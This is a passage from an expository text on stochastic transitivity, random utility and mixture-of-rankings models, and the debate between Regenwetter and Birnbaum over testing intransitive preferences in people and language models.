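Weak stochastic transitivity suits tests of a chooser that has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. If the chooser errs less than half the time on every pair, the majority choice always matches the ranking, so a majority cycle rules out this kind of chooser. But the test doesn't distinguish a change of ranking from an inconsistency within one. For this reason, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individual preferences.

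GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Unless the cycle is due to sampling noise, it rules out a fixed ranking with occasional errors, but the model could still have used different rankings for different answers.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Researchers use the term "random utility model" for two classes of model, which have different implications for stochastic transitivity.

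In the narrow sense, each option has one fixed score, and the chooser adds random noise to each score before comparing them. The noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that the draw for one option does not affect the draw for another and that all options have the same noise distribution. The choice probability is then an increasing function of the score difference:

P(x,y) = F(θ(x) − θ(y))

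If x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, the gap between x and z is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. P(x,z) is then at least as large as both P(x,y) and P(y,z), so the strong condition holds for any shape of noise, provided the noise has the same distribution for every option. The dice described earlier have independent noise with a different shape for each option, and they violate even the weak condition.

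In a general random utility model, the utilities may have any joint distribution that rules out ties, so they may vary by different amounts and be correlated. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, and any ranking can be written as a set of utilities. The model is therefore equivalent to a mix of rankings, as Block and Marschak proved in 1960. It can violate even weak stochastic transitivity, as an equal mix of Condorcet's three rankings does.

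Research on language models uses both classes. The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model in the narrow sense. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, with a separate variance for each option, is usually a random utility model only in the general sense. Chawla and colleagues use the narrow definition and write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong condition. This is true of the Thurstone model with equal variances and independent draws, but not with unequal variances. Their rejection of "any random utility model" therefore applies only to the narrow class. The general class includes mixes of rankings, which they themselves propose as the explanation.

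The Bradley–Terry model also implies more than the strong condition. He and Natenzon describe a result by Duncan Luce that its choice probabilities satisfy a product rule:

P(x,y) × P(y,z) × P(z,x) = P(x,z) × P(z,y) × P(y,x)

If the three answers are independent, the Bradley–Terry model implies that cycles in the two directions are equally likely. A chooser can break this rule and still meet the strong condition, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit does not show that the strong condition fails. "MST" usually means moderate stochastic transitivity, but in the appendix of Chawla and colleagues it is a multiplicative measure of cycles.

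### Unequal noise

A Thurstone model with unequal variances can break the strong condition with a single order of means. Let options A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1, with independent draws. Then

P(A,B) = Φ(0.5 / √(2² + 0.1²)) = Φ(0.25) = 0.60
P(B,C) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(3.54) = 0.9998
P(A,C) = Φ(1 / √(2² + 0.1²)) = Φ(0.50) = 0.69

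The strong condition requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.9998, so it fails by a wide margin. The moderate condition requires only 0.60 and the weak condition 0.50, so both hold. The utility of A varies so much that A is chosen over C about as often as over B. The utilities of B and C barely vary, so the small difference between them decides nearly every choice between B and C.

Three decisive characters could produce the same probabilities. If 60 percent of answers follow the ranking A, B, C, 9 percent follow B, A, C and 31 percent follow B, C, A, the pooled probabilities are 0.60 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C. A violation of the strong condition does not prove that a model has several lasting characters, because the same data could come from one chooser that is uncertain about A.

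Thurstone models cannot break the moderate condition, however, even if their utilities are correlated. He and Natenzon show this by writing them as "moderate utility" models, which have the form

P(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y))

Here u(x) is the value of x, F is increasing, and d(x,y) measures how different the two options are. The function d must behave like a distance, so d(x,z) cannot exceed d(x,y) + d(y,z). In a Thurstone model, d(x,y) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, which has this property.

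The moderate condition follows from comparing ratios of utility gap to distance. If u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), the utility gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. The distance between x and z is at most the sum of the corresponding distances, so the ratio for x and z is at least the smaller of the other two ratios. In the example above, the ratios are 0.25 for A and B, 3.54 for B and C, and 0.50 for A and C. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any choice probabilities that meet their version of the moderate condition fit some moderate utility model.

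### Similar options

Violations of the strong condition can also arise because similar options are easier to compare. In an example by the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the one without, but still hesitates between it and the pony. The strong condition would require the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

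Experiments have found many violations of this kind, including in judgments of area, choices between lotteries and the mating choices of frogs (He and Natenzon). *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) adds an example with snacks. In the table, x, y and z are in order of majority preference, with ties allowed.

| Choices | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Strong minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rectangle is larger | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
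| Lotteries | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Frog calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

All four sets of choices meet the moderate condition. The rectangle choices are the clearest evidence for an effect of similarity, because the task has a correct answer and differences in taste should not matter. Rectangle x was slightly larger than y and z, which had equal areas. People identified x as the larger more often when the other rectangle had a similar shape.

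The snack data could have either explanation. KitKat and M&M's may be easier to compare because both are chocolate, or people may have different tastes. Si shows that four groups with fixed rankings would produce exactly the same figures:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

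Si tested both explanations on the full snack data and on an image similarity experiment. Differences between people explained more of the data than comparison difficulty did, even though that explanation allows fewer patterns. This is good evidence that pooling can be mistaken for comparison difficulty, but the experiments pooled answers from different people, so they do not show how much a single language model's ranking varies.

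Similarity could well matter for language models too. Each Moral Machine item that Chawla and colleagues used combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so two items can describe the same type of person, crossing legally in one and illegally in the other. Like the two bicycles, such a pair may be easier to compare than two different types of person.

Options further apart in a ranking need not be easier to compare. Suppose a single chooser ranks x above y and y above z, but finds x and z unusually hard to compare. P(x,y) and P(y,z) could then both be 0.9 while P(x,z) is only 0.6, which meets only the weak condition. Si notes that no mix of rankings could produce these figures. A mix of rankings can, however, produce a majority cycle, which comparison difficulty alone cannot explain.

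### Correlated noise and attributes

The utilities of similar options may also rise and fall together. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The utilities of x and y have a correlation of 0.98, and z is independent of both. The difference between x and y then has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1.41 for the other two pairs. This gives P(x,y) = 0.84, P(y,z) = 0.61 and P(x,z) = 0.66, which violates the strong condition even though the variances are equal.

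Two jokes about the same subject might have correlated noise. If a model's liking for the subject varied from answer to answer, both jokes would gain or lose together against a third, while the comparison between them would stay fairly stable. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate correlated noise from multiple rankings without modelling the correlations explicitly. If the noise can have any joint distribution, choice probabilities cannot distinguish the two, because a general random utility model is equivalent to a mix of rankings.

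A chooser may also compare options attribute by attribute instead of scoring each one overall. In Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, a chooser comparing two options ignores the features they share, picks one of the remaining features with probability proportional to its importance, and chooses the option that has it. Suppose the options are a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome. The features found only in Paris have a total weight of 10, those found only in Rome 10, and the bonus 1. The chooser always picks Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, because the bonus is the only difference. It picks plain Paris over Rome with probability 10/20 = 0.50, and Paris with the bonus over Rome with probability 11/21 = 0.52. This breaks the strong condition, but He and Natenzon show that elimination by aspects always meets the moderate one.

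Other attribute rules can break all three conditions. Suppose a chooser buys the cheaper of two products unless their prices differ by less than $2, in which case it buys the better one. Product x costs $1, y costs $2.50 and z costs $4, and quality rises with price. The chooser picks y over x and z over y, because each price difference is $1.50, but picks x over z because they are $3 apart. This cycle occurs every time, without noise or a change of character, so the chooser really is intransitive. Tversky studied such rules, called lexicographic semiorders, in 1969.

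### What each condition can rule out

The table shows which conditions each source of choices can break. These are violations in the true probabilities; sampling noise can produce others.

| Source of the choices | Conditions it can break |
|---|---|
| One score per option, independent and identical noise | None |
| Thurstone model with any variances or correlations | Strong |
| Elimination by aspects | Strong |
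| One ranking, with error rates below one half that differ by pair | Strong, moderate |
| Independent utilities with a different noise shape for each option | All three |
| Several characters with consistent rankings | All three |
| Lexicographic semiorder | All three |

A violation of the strong condition rules out only the first source. A violation of the moderate condition also rules out Thurstone models and elimination by aspects, so it is much better evidence against a single noisy scale. A violation of the weak condition also rules out a single ranking with errors, but the choices could still come from several characters or from an intransitive chooser.

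Sampling noise matters most for the strong condition. A chooser with the fixed ranking x, y, z and a 10 percent error rate on every pair has a true probability of 0.9 for all three pairs, so it satisfies the strong condition exactly. In a sample, each of the three estimates is equally likely to be the highest. Ties aside, the estimate for P(x,z) will fall below at least one of the other two, violating the strong condition, in two thirds of samples, however many answers the researchers collect. A count of violations means little unless researchers compare it with the number expected from sampling noise.

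Choice data that meet one of these conditions rule out far fewer explanations than data that violate it. A chooser that flips a coin for every question meets all three conditions, because all its choice probabilities are one half. A mixture of two characters with opposite rankings also meets them. If 70 percent of answers follow the ranking x, y, z and the rest follow z, y, x, then the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are all 0.7. A single ranking with a 30 percent error rate gives the same probabilities.

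Si's results imply that, with up to five options, any probabilities that meet the moderate condition fit some mix of rankings. With six options, only the strong condition guarantees this, and with seven or more, neither condition does. Si gives an example with seven options in a fixed order. The chooser prefers the earlier of two options almost always if they are at least three places apart, but only slightly more than half the time if they are closer. These choices meet the strong condition, but no mix of rankings can produce them. To get near-even results for close options, the rankings would often have to reverse them, and that many reversals would also change the order of options further apart.

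## The mixture model and the dispute over human intransitivity

Stochastic transitivity compares pooled choices with one order of the options. To test for several orders, researchers need a different hypothesis. The mixture model supposes that each choice follows a linear order drawn from some distribution over linear orders. If w(r) is the weight of ranking r, then

P(x,y) = the sum of w(r) over all rankings r that place x above y

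The weights can take any values that add up to 1, so a chooser may have a single ranking or use all the possible ones. But the model doesn't allow for mistakes, so every answer must follow the ranking the chooser has at that moment. Regenwetter and colleagues propose it as the proper test of transitivity in people. On their account, a person passes through different mental states and has a consistent ranking in each, like the adviser who preferred whichever place was nearest to that day's classroom.

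### The triangle inequality

Three options have six rankings, and it may seem that these could produce any choice probabilities if the weights are free. They cannot. Every ranking that places x above y and y above z also places x above z, so P(x,z) is at least the combined weight of the rankings that do both. Suppose 90 percent of the weight is on rankings with x above y, and 90 percent is on rankings with y above z. At most 10 percent of the weight fails each requirement, so at least 80 percent meets both. In general the overlap is at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1, which gives the triangle inequality:

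P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

This is equivalent to the limit of 2 on the sum of the three links of a cycle, because P(z,x) = 1 − P(x,z). The same limit on the opposite cycle gives P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≥ 0.

With three options, any choice probabilities that satisfy both inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. The three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the cube's eight corners are the eight possible sets of firm answers. Six corners are rankings, and the other two, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the ranking corners, so the mixtures fill the solid with those six corners. That solid is the cube with the two opposite cycle corners sliced off, one by each inequality. Each slice removes a sixth of the volume, so the mixtures fill two thirds of the cube.

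### The linear ordering polytope

The same construction works for more options. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the choice probabilities are a point in a space with that many dimensions. The n! rankings are the corners of a solid called the linear ordering polytope, and testing the mixture model means checking whether the choice probabilities lie inside it. For five options, the polytope has 120 corners in ten dimensions. Choice probabilities lie inside it exactly when they satisfy 20 triangle inequalities, two for each of the ten triples.

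With six options, choice probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture of rankings. Suppose the options are a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The chooser always picks a b over an a with a different number, and picks each option half the time in every other pair. These probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality. In a mixture that fit them, every ranking would have to place each b above the a's with different numbers. A ranking that placed a₁ above b₁ would therefore place b₂ above a₁ and b₁ above a₂. It would then place b₂ above a₂ and, by the same reasoning, b₃ above a₃. Each ranking could thus place at most one a above the b with the same number, so the probabilities of picking a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and a₃ over b₃ could add up to at most 1. For this chooser they add up to 1.5.

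The full list of inequalities grows quickly with the number of options. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* gives 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. For larger sets, researchers can search for suitable weights instead of checking inequalities. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma set up this search as a linear program. The program finds the smallest total weight on rankings that gives every option at least its observed share in every pair. The total cannot fall below 1, because the two shares in a pair add up to 1, and it equals 1 exactly when some mixture fits the data.

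Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many to list, so the program starts with a few and adds another only if it would reduce the total. This method is called column generation. Smeulders and colleagues tried it on sets of 20 options. Ten sets of random probabilities all lay outside the polytope, which the program established in about six seconds on average. Confirming a true mixture took longer, averaging 32 seconds for mixtures of 20 rankings and 21 minutes for mixtures of five. A point built from only a few rankings tends to lie near the surface of the polytope, where few combinations of rankings can reproduce it.

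### Two tests that can disagree

Passing either the mixture test or the weak condition does not imply passing the other. The table gives one example of each possible outcome for three options.

| P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Holds | Possible |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Holds | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Violated | Possible |
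| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Violated | Impossible |

If P(x,y) and P(y,z) are 1 and P(x,z) is 0.5, the weak condition holds because it only requires P(x,z) to be at least 0.5. No mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, however, since every ranking in it would have to place x above y and y above z, which would make P(x,z) equal to 1. If the three probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, they form a majority cycle, but a mixture can produce them by splitting 80 percent of its weight equally among Condorcet's three rankings and 20 percent equally among their reverses.

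Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality "more restrictive than weak stochastic transitivity", but it is more restrictive only in that it admits a smaller share of all possible probabilities. With three options, the triangle inequality admits two thirds and weak stochastic transitivity admits three quarters. With five options, weak stochastic transitivity admits 11.7 percent and the triangle inequality admits even less. A researcher who wants to know whether choices fit one ranking with errors or several rankings without errors has to test both conditions.

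### Tversky's gambles

The dispute over human intransitivity goes back to *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which describes an experiment designed to produce cycles. The experiment used five gambles in which a higher payoff came with a lower chance of winning. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated it with the payoffs converted to 2007 dollars, as shown in this table.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
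|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a sector on a wheel, which made small differences hard to see. Tversky proposed that people compare such gambles one attribute at a time. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person may ignore that difference and take the higher payoff, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference between a and e is 4/24, which is too large to ignore, so the same person chooses e. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder, like buying the cheaper product unless the prices are close.

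Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between so they would not remember their earlier answers. He concluded from the majority cycles in their choices that "consistent and predictable intransitivities can be demonstrated".

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data from Tversky's experiment with the correct sampling distribution and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of this correction.

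### The reanalysis and a new experiment

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the mixture model instead of the weak condition. An ordinary significance test does not work here because, when the observed proportions fall outside the polytope, the best-fitting mixture lies on its surface. The usual test statistic then follows a weighted blend of several chi-square distributions rather than just one. The weights depend on the shape of the surface near the best fit, and Davis-Stober had published a method for calculating them in 2009.

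Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions outside the polytope, but only one was significantly so (p = 0.01). Another had a p value of about 0.05. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the eight came from a group of 18. If the other ten would have passed, a single significant result is unremarkable, because testing 18 transitive people at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 60 percent of the time.

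The number of broken inequalities was a poor guide to the p value. One participant broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities and had a p value of 0.34. Another broke only one, but by a larger margin, and had a p value of 0.20. Counting cycles can mislead in a similar way. If someone ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 by size but reverses the pair 0 and 2, the result contains one cyclic triple. Reversing the pair 0 and 101 instead creates 100 cyclic triples, even though only one answer is out of place in each case.

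The reanalysis also covered 107 data sets in which researchers had pooled answers across people. Twelve had proportions outside the polytope, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. But because the answers were pooled, this is weak evidence about any individual. Only two earlier studies had collected large samples from individuals without selecting them first. In one, none of five people violated the model significantly, while in the other, four of 12 gray jays did. If all 12 birds had satisfied the model, a test at the 5 percent level would find four or more violations only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the jays are a real exception to the general pattern.

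For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 undergraduates without screening them. The experiment used three sets of five gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, a second cash set in which every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Participants compared every pair within a set 20 times. Including practice questions and distractors, each person made 818 choices and played one of the chosen gambles for real.

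The design gave 54 sets of choices, one for each person and gamble set. Eighteen of these fell outside the polytope, but only two did so significantly. Chance alone could produce two such results in 54 tests, and Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that the participants' preferences were transitive but varied. However, both results came from the same person and had p values below 0.01. This is harder to attribute to chance than two results near the 5 percent threshold from different people, so one of the 18 people may not have fit the model.

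They also checked whether their test could detect violations. They drew 1,000 random points outside the polytope, simulated 20 answers per pair for each, and correctly rejected the mixture model for 76.6 percent of them. None of the simulated data sets landed inside the polytope. The mixture model is therefore easy to refute if the true probabilities could be anything. The simulation did not cover intransitive choosers whose probabilities lie inside the polytope, and no amount of choice data could reveal them.

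Regenwetter and colleagues' own counts of cycles suggest that this matters. They grouped each person's answers into 20 rounds, each containing one answer to every pair, and counted the cyclic triples. Five options can form at most five cyclic triples per round, or 100 over 20 rounds, and coin flips would give 50 on average. One person had 49 cyclic triples in the second cash set, yet the choice proportions fitted the mixture model perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues take such cases as evidence that cycle counts are uninformative, but the cases also show that someone whose answers are as cyclic as coin flips can pass the test.

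### The same averages from cyclic answers

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the weak condition is a poor test and that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is thin. But he objected that the triangle inequality has the same defect, because it too uses only the average for each pair. People with cyclic preferences can produce the same averages as people with consistent preferences.

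A short calculation proves the point. Suppose one third of a person's answers come from a state with a perfect cycle, which always chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. The other two thirds are coin flips. Then

P(x,y) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3
P(y,z) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3
P(x,z) = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

Three equally weighted characters with Condorcet's rankings produce exactly these probabilities, but the person in the calculation above has no ranking in either state. The probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and more data would only confirm this. In a more extreme example from Birnbaum, 66 of 100 rounds contain one cycle and the other 34 contain the opposite cycle. The averages are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, which satisfy the triangle inequality although every round is intransitive.

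The triangle inequality can also mislead in the other direction if people make mistakes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) considers a person with the fixed ranking x, y, z who errs 10 percent of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 30 percent of the time on x against z. The choice probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which violate the inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, more than the limit of 1. Bob's adviser has the same figures. Distance from a classroom cannot explain them, but one unchanging ranking with unequal error rates can. A violation therefore rules out an error-free mixture of rankings, but it does not rule out transitive preferences.

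### What response patterns add

Birnbaum's remedy is to analyse response patterns, the joint record of answers to several pairs in one session. In the example with one third cyclic answers, suppose the person stays in the same state for a whole session and answers all three questions. The cycle then appears in 5/12 of sessions (42 percent) and the opposite cycle in 1/12 (8 percent), so half of the response patterns are cyclic. Three Condorcet characters who each answer a whole session produce the same averages but no cycles.

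How informative the patterns are depends on how long a state lasts. The table shows this using the earlier example, in which the pooled choices of three characters with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 form a cycle. It compares a person who flips a coin for every question with two ways of drawing the characters.

| Answers in one session | One character answers all three | New character for each question | Coin flips |
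|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking x, y, z | 40% | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| Ranking y, z, x | 35% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Ranking z, x, y | 25% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Ranking y, x, z | 0% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Ranking x, z, y | 0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Ranking z, y, x | 0% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Cycle x over y, y over z, z over x | 0% | 29.3% | 12.5% |
| Opposite cycle | 0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Either cycle | 0% | 33% | 25% |

If a new character answers each question, the cycle is the most common pattern, although no character's preferences are cyclic, and three rankings appear that no character holds. Twenty sessions are enough to distinguish this from one character answering all three questions, because independent draws would produce no cycles in only about one in 2,800 experiments of that size.

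If every answer is drawn independently, recording the pattern of answers adds no information beyond the average choice probabilities. The probability of a pattern is then the product of the three choice probabilities, so any two explanations with the same averages predict the same patterns. For example, if the state changed at random before every question, the cyclic state mixed with coin flips and the three Condorcet characters would both produce cycles in a third of sessions.

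Researchers can ask a language model questions in separate conversations or in the same one. Answers to the same prompt in separate conversations are independent draws, so grouping them into artificial sessions adds no information beyond the averages. To get informative patterns, researchers must ask several questions in one conversation, where an earlier answer may influence a later one.

### Are people's choices independent?

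Regenwetter and colleagues' significance tests assume that choices are independent and identically distributed. This means that a person's answer to a question doesn't help predict their next answer to it or their answer to a related question, and that the choice probabilities stay the same throughout the experiment. The distractor questions were meant to ensure that these conditions held. Birnbaum objected that they had assumed independence without testing it.

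He then tested it on their data. For each of the 18 participants, he measured how closely the answers in each pair of rounds agreed and compared this with how far apart the rounds were. For 15 participants, agreement fell as the distance grew, and the median correlation across all 18 was −0.58. If agreement did not depend on distance, the probability of 15 or more such cases would be 0.004. He suggests that people's preferences drift. For example, a person who gradually gives more weight to small chances of winning could start out preferring the safest gamble and end with the opposite ranking.

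Even with this kind of drift, if each round follows a single ranking, then each round satisfies the triangle inequality, and so does the average over any number of rounds. But drift may make the p values of the 2011 tests inaccurate, and response patterns could then contain information that the averages lack.

Among Tversky's gambles, participant 4 chose a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent, and d over a 80 percent. This is the kind of cycle that Tversky predicted. The four proportions add up to 3.35, above the limit of 3 for a mixture of rankings, but the test of the mixture model gave a p value of 0.09. Birnbaum looked at the separate rounds and found all four choices in the cycle in 12 of 20. With independent draws from consistent rankings, the probability of this cycle in a given round is at most (3/4)⁴, or 0.32, and the probability of 12 or more such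 rounds is at most 0.008. Birnbaum does not claim that the cycle is real, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, and this was the most striking result among 18 people.

### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that errors, rather than choices, are independent of one another. The model assumes that a person has one fixed set of true preferences during a short session. These preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they may change between sessions. Within a session, each answer differs from the true preference with a probability that depends on the pair.

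Researchers estimate the error rates by asking each question twice in a session. If e is the error rate for a pair and p is the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers x, then

P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
P(y both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The last line does not contain p, so the rate of reversals gives the error rate directly. If someone reverses 18 percent of answers within a session, e is 0.10. With e known, the share of sessions in which the person chooses x both times gives p. A true change of preference can happen only between sessions, so the model can separate such changes from mistakes.

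With three options and each pair presented twice, a session has 8 × 8 = 64 possible response patterns. The model uses three error rates and the shares of the eight possible sets of true preferences, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. To test transitivity, researchers set the shares of both cycles to zero and check whether the model fits significantly worse.

Birnbaum illustrates this with invented data for 200 rounds. The person chooses A over B with a frequency of 0.795, B over C with 0.600 and C over A with 0.595. These sum to 1.99, just under the limit of 2, so the averages are compatible with a mixture of rankings. But 71 rounds contain the full cycle, compared with the 55 that independent draws would give. The model fits the data almost perfectly if the person's true preferences form that cycle in 66 percent of rounds and follow the ranking A, C, B in 34 percent, with error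 rates of about 0.2. No mixture of rankings with errors fits the data acceptably.

Real choices also fit a model with independent errors better than one with independent answers. Birnbaum reanalysed an experiment in which 327 people answered ten questions about gambles twice. For one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times and 75 chose the riskier gamble both times. If the two answers were independent, we would expect about 143 and 37. The independence model fitted all ten pairs badly, while the true-and-error model fitted them all with the same number of parameters. The drift within individuals is better evidence against the mixture test, because people with different tastes will produce a result like Birnbaum's even if each person's own answers are independent.

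### Evidence from new gambles

When Birnbaum applied his model to Tversky-style gambles, he found very few cycles. In 2007, he and Gutierrez estimated that about 1 percent of people were truly intransitive for one set of three gambles. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment failed to reproduce his results.

In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna got a different result with another kind of gamble. They asked 100 people to choose among gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

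Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found cycles in these data, but mostly in the opposite direction. For the three gambles above, 26 of the 100 people gave the same complete cycle both times. He estimated that, on average across all 11 sets of gambles, 18 percent of people truly had such a cycle.

The estimate depends on a model that did not fit all of the data. It fitted poorly for X, Y and Z because many more people abandoned the cycle between the two rounds than adopted it. Butler and Pogrebna had asked participants to rank the gambles between the rounds, which may have changed their preferences. The model did fit the data for two other sets of gambles, giving estimates of 34 and 38 percent.

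Birnbaum's 2021 experiment collected enough answers from each person to study individuals. He gave 24 students four of these sets of gambles in 30 sessions, asking every question twice per session, and excluded two students who seemed to answer at random. Seven of the other 22 showed significant evidence of having cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One of them had the likelier-winner cycle in an estimated 95 percent of cases.

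Three of the seven students satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. One of them gave mostly transitive answers for two of the four sets in the early sessions, then gave the same cycle for all four sets, without exception, in the last eight. Pooled over the 30 sessions, this student's choices still satisfied the triangle inequality for every set. The true-and-error model did not fit these choices well, but eight sessions of identical cycles are convincing evidence of intransitivity without any model. This is a real case of the problem that Birnbaum had earlier shown with invented data.

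### The replies

Regenwetter and colleagues had already given a practical reason for using averages. Five options have 1,024 possible response patterns, so a full analysis has 1,023 free parameters, compared with ten for the averages. In an experiment of realistic size, most patterns would never be observed. In their 2011 reply to Birnbaum, written with Ying Guo, they argued that analysing response patterns requires much more data. Birnbaum's later design supports this, since each student made 780 choices and he could still analyse only three options at a time.

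Regenwetter and colleagues also distrust explanations that rely on error. Earlier studies had defended transitivity by assuming error rates above 25 percent, and they find a theory unsatisfying if it allows rates close to one half. If a person chooses x over y 55 percent of the time, they would rather conclude that the person's preference varies than that it is fixed and the person errs in 45 percent of trials. Birnbaum partly answers this objection by using repeated questions to estimate the error rate, instead of choosing whatever rate makes the theory fit. His estimates still assume that no true preference changes within a session, so the model counts any such change as an error.

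In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, challenged the evidence against independence. They argued that Birnbaum's tests had unknown false positive rates, that the results did not replicate within participants, and that he had passed over an existing test with known properties. Birnbaum answered that in their own simulations his test had a false positive rate of 4.7 percent instead of the intended 5 percent, which would make his evidence slightly stronger. His 2021 experiment supports his main point, that independence is violated. For 21 of 22 students, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was significant for 15 of them.

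Both sides reject the weak condition as a test of transitive preferences, and both find little evidence that Tversky's gambles produce cycles in most people. They disagree about whether averages can settle the question of transitivity. Birnbaum has the stronger argument here, because the counterexamples follow from arithmetic and his students include real cases. Whether his own model is the best replacement is still open. Butler, replying to the reanalysis in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (2020), accepts the model as a coherent alternative but notes that not everyone considers it uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

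## How averaging can make incoherent choices look coherent

Averaging is often the right way to treat answers that vary. Suppose a chooser has the fixed ranking x, y, z but answers each question wrongly 30 percent of the time. If a researcher asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the researcher instead asks about each pair 21 times and keeps the majority answer, that answer is wrong only 2.6 percent of the time. The majority answers then usually recover the chooser's ranking, and the chance of a cycle falls to about 2.6 percent.

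The same procedure can produce a ranking that no contributor has. Suppose two wordings of the same questions give these choice probabilities:

| | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x |
| Second wording | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | The opposite cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking x, y, z |

The average meets the weak, moderate and strong conditions and the triangle inequality, although each wording on its own breaks all four.

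Experimenters who study people often have to accept this risk. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* explains that they pool because each person gives few responses and each item can be used only once per person. Pooling assumes that people do not differ from one another and that items do not either. When they do, the pooled data can have properties that hold for no individual. Researchers have less reason to pool language model data, because they can often read a choice probability directly from a single prompt.

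### Why averages tend to pass

A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The linear ordering polytope, which contains all the choice probabilities that mixtures of rankings can produce, is convex because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. As Wasson and colleagues note, the average must therefore pass the mixture test if every contributor passes, but it may also pass when some or all contributors fail.

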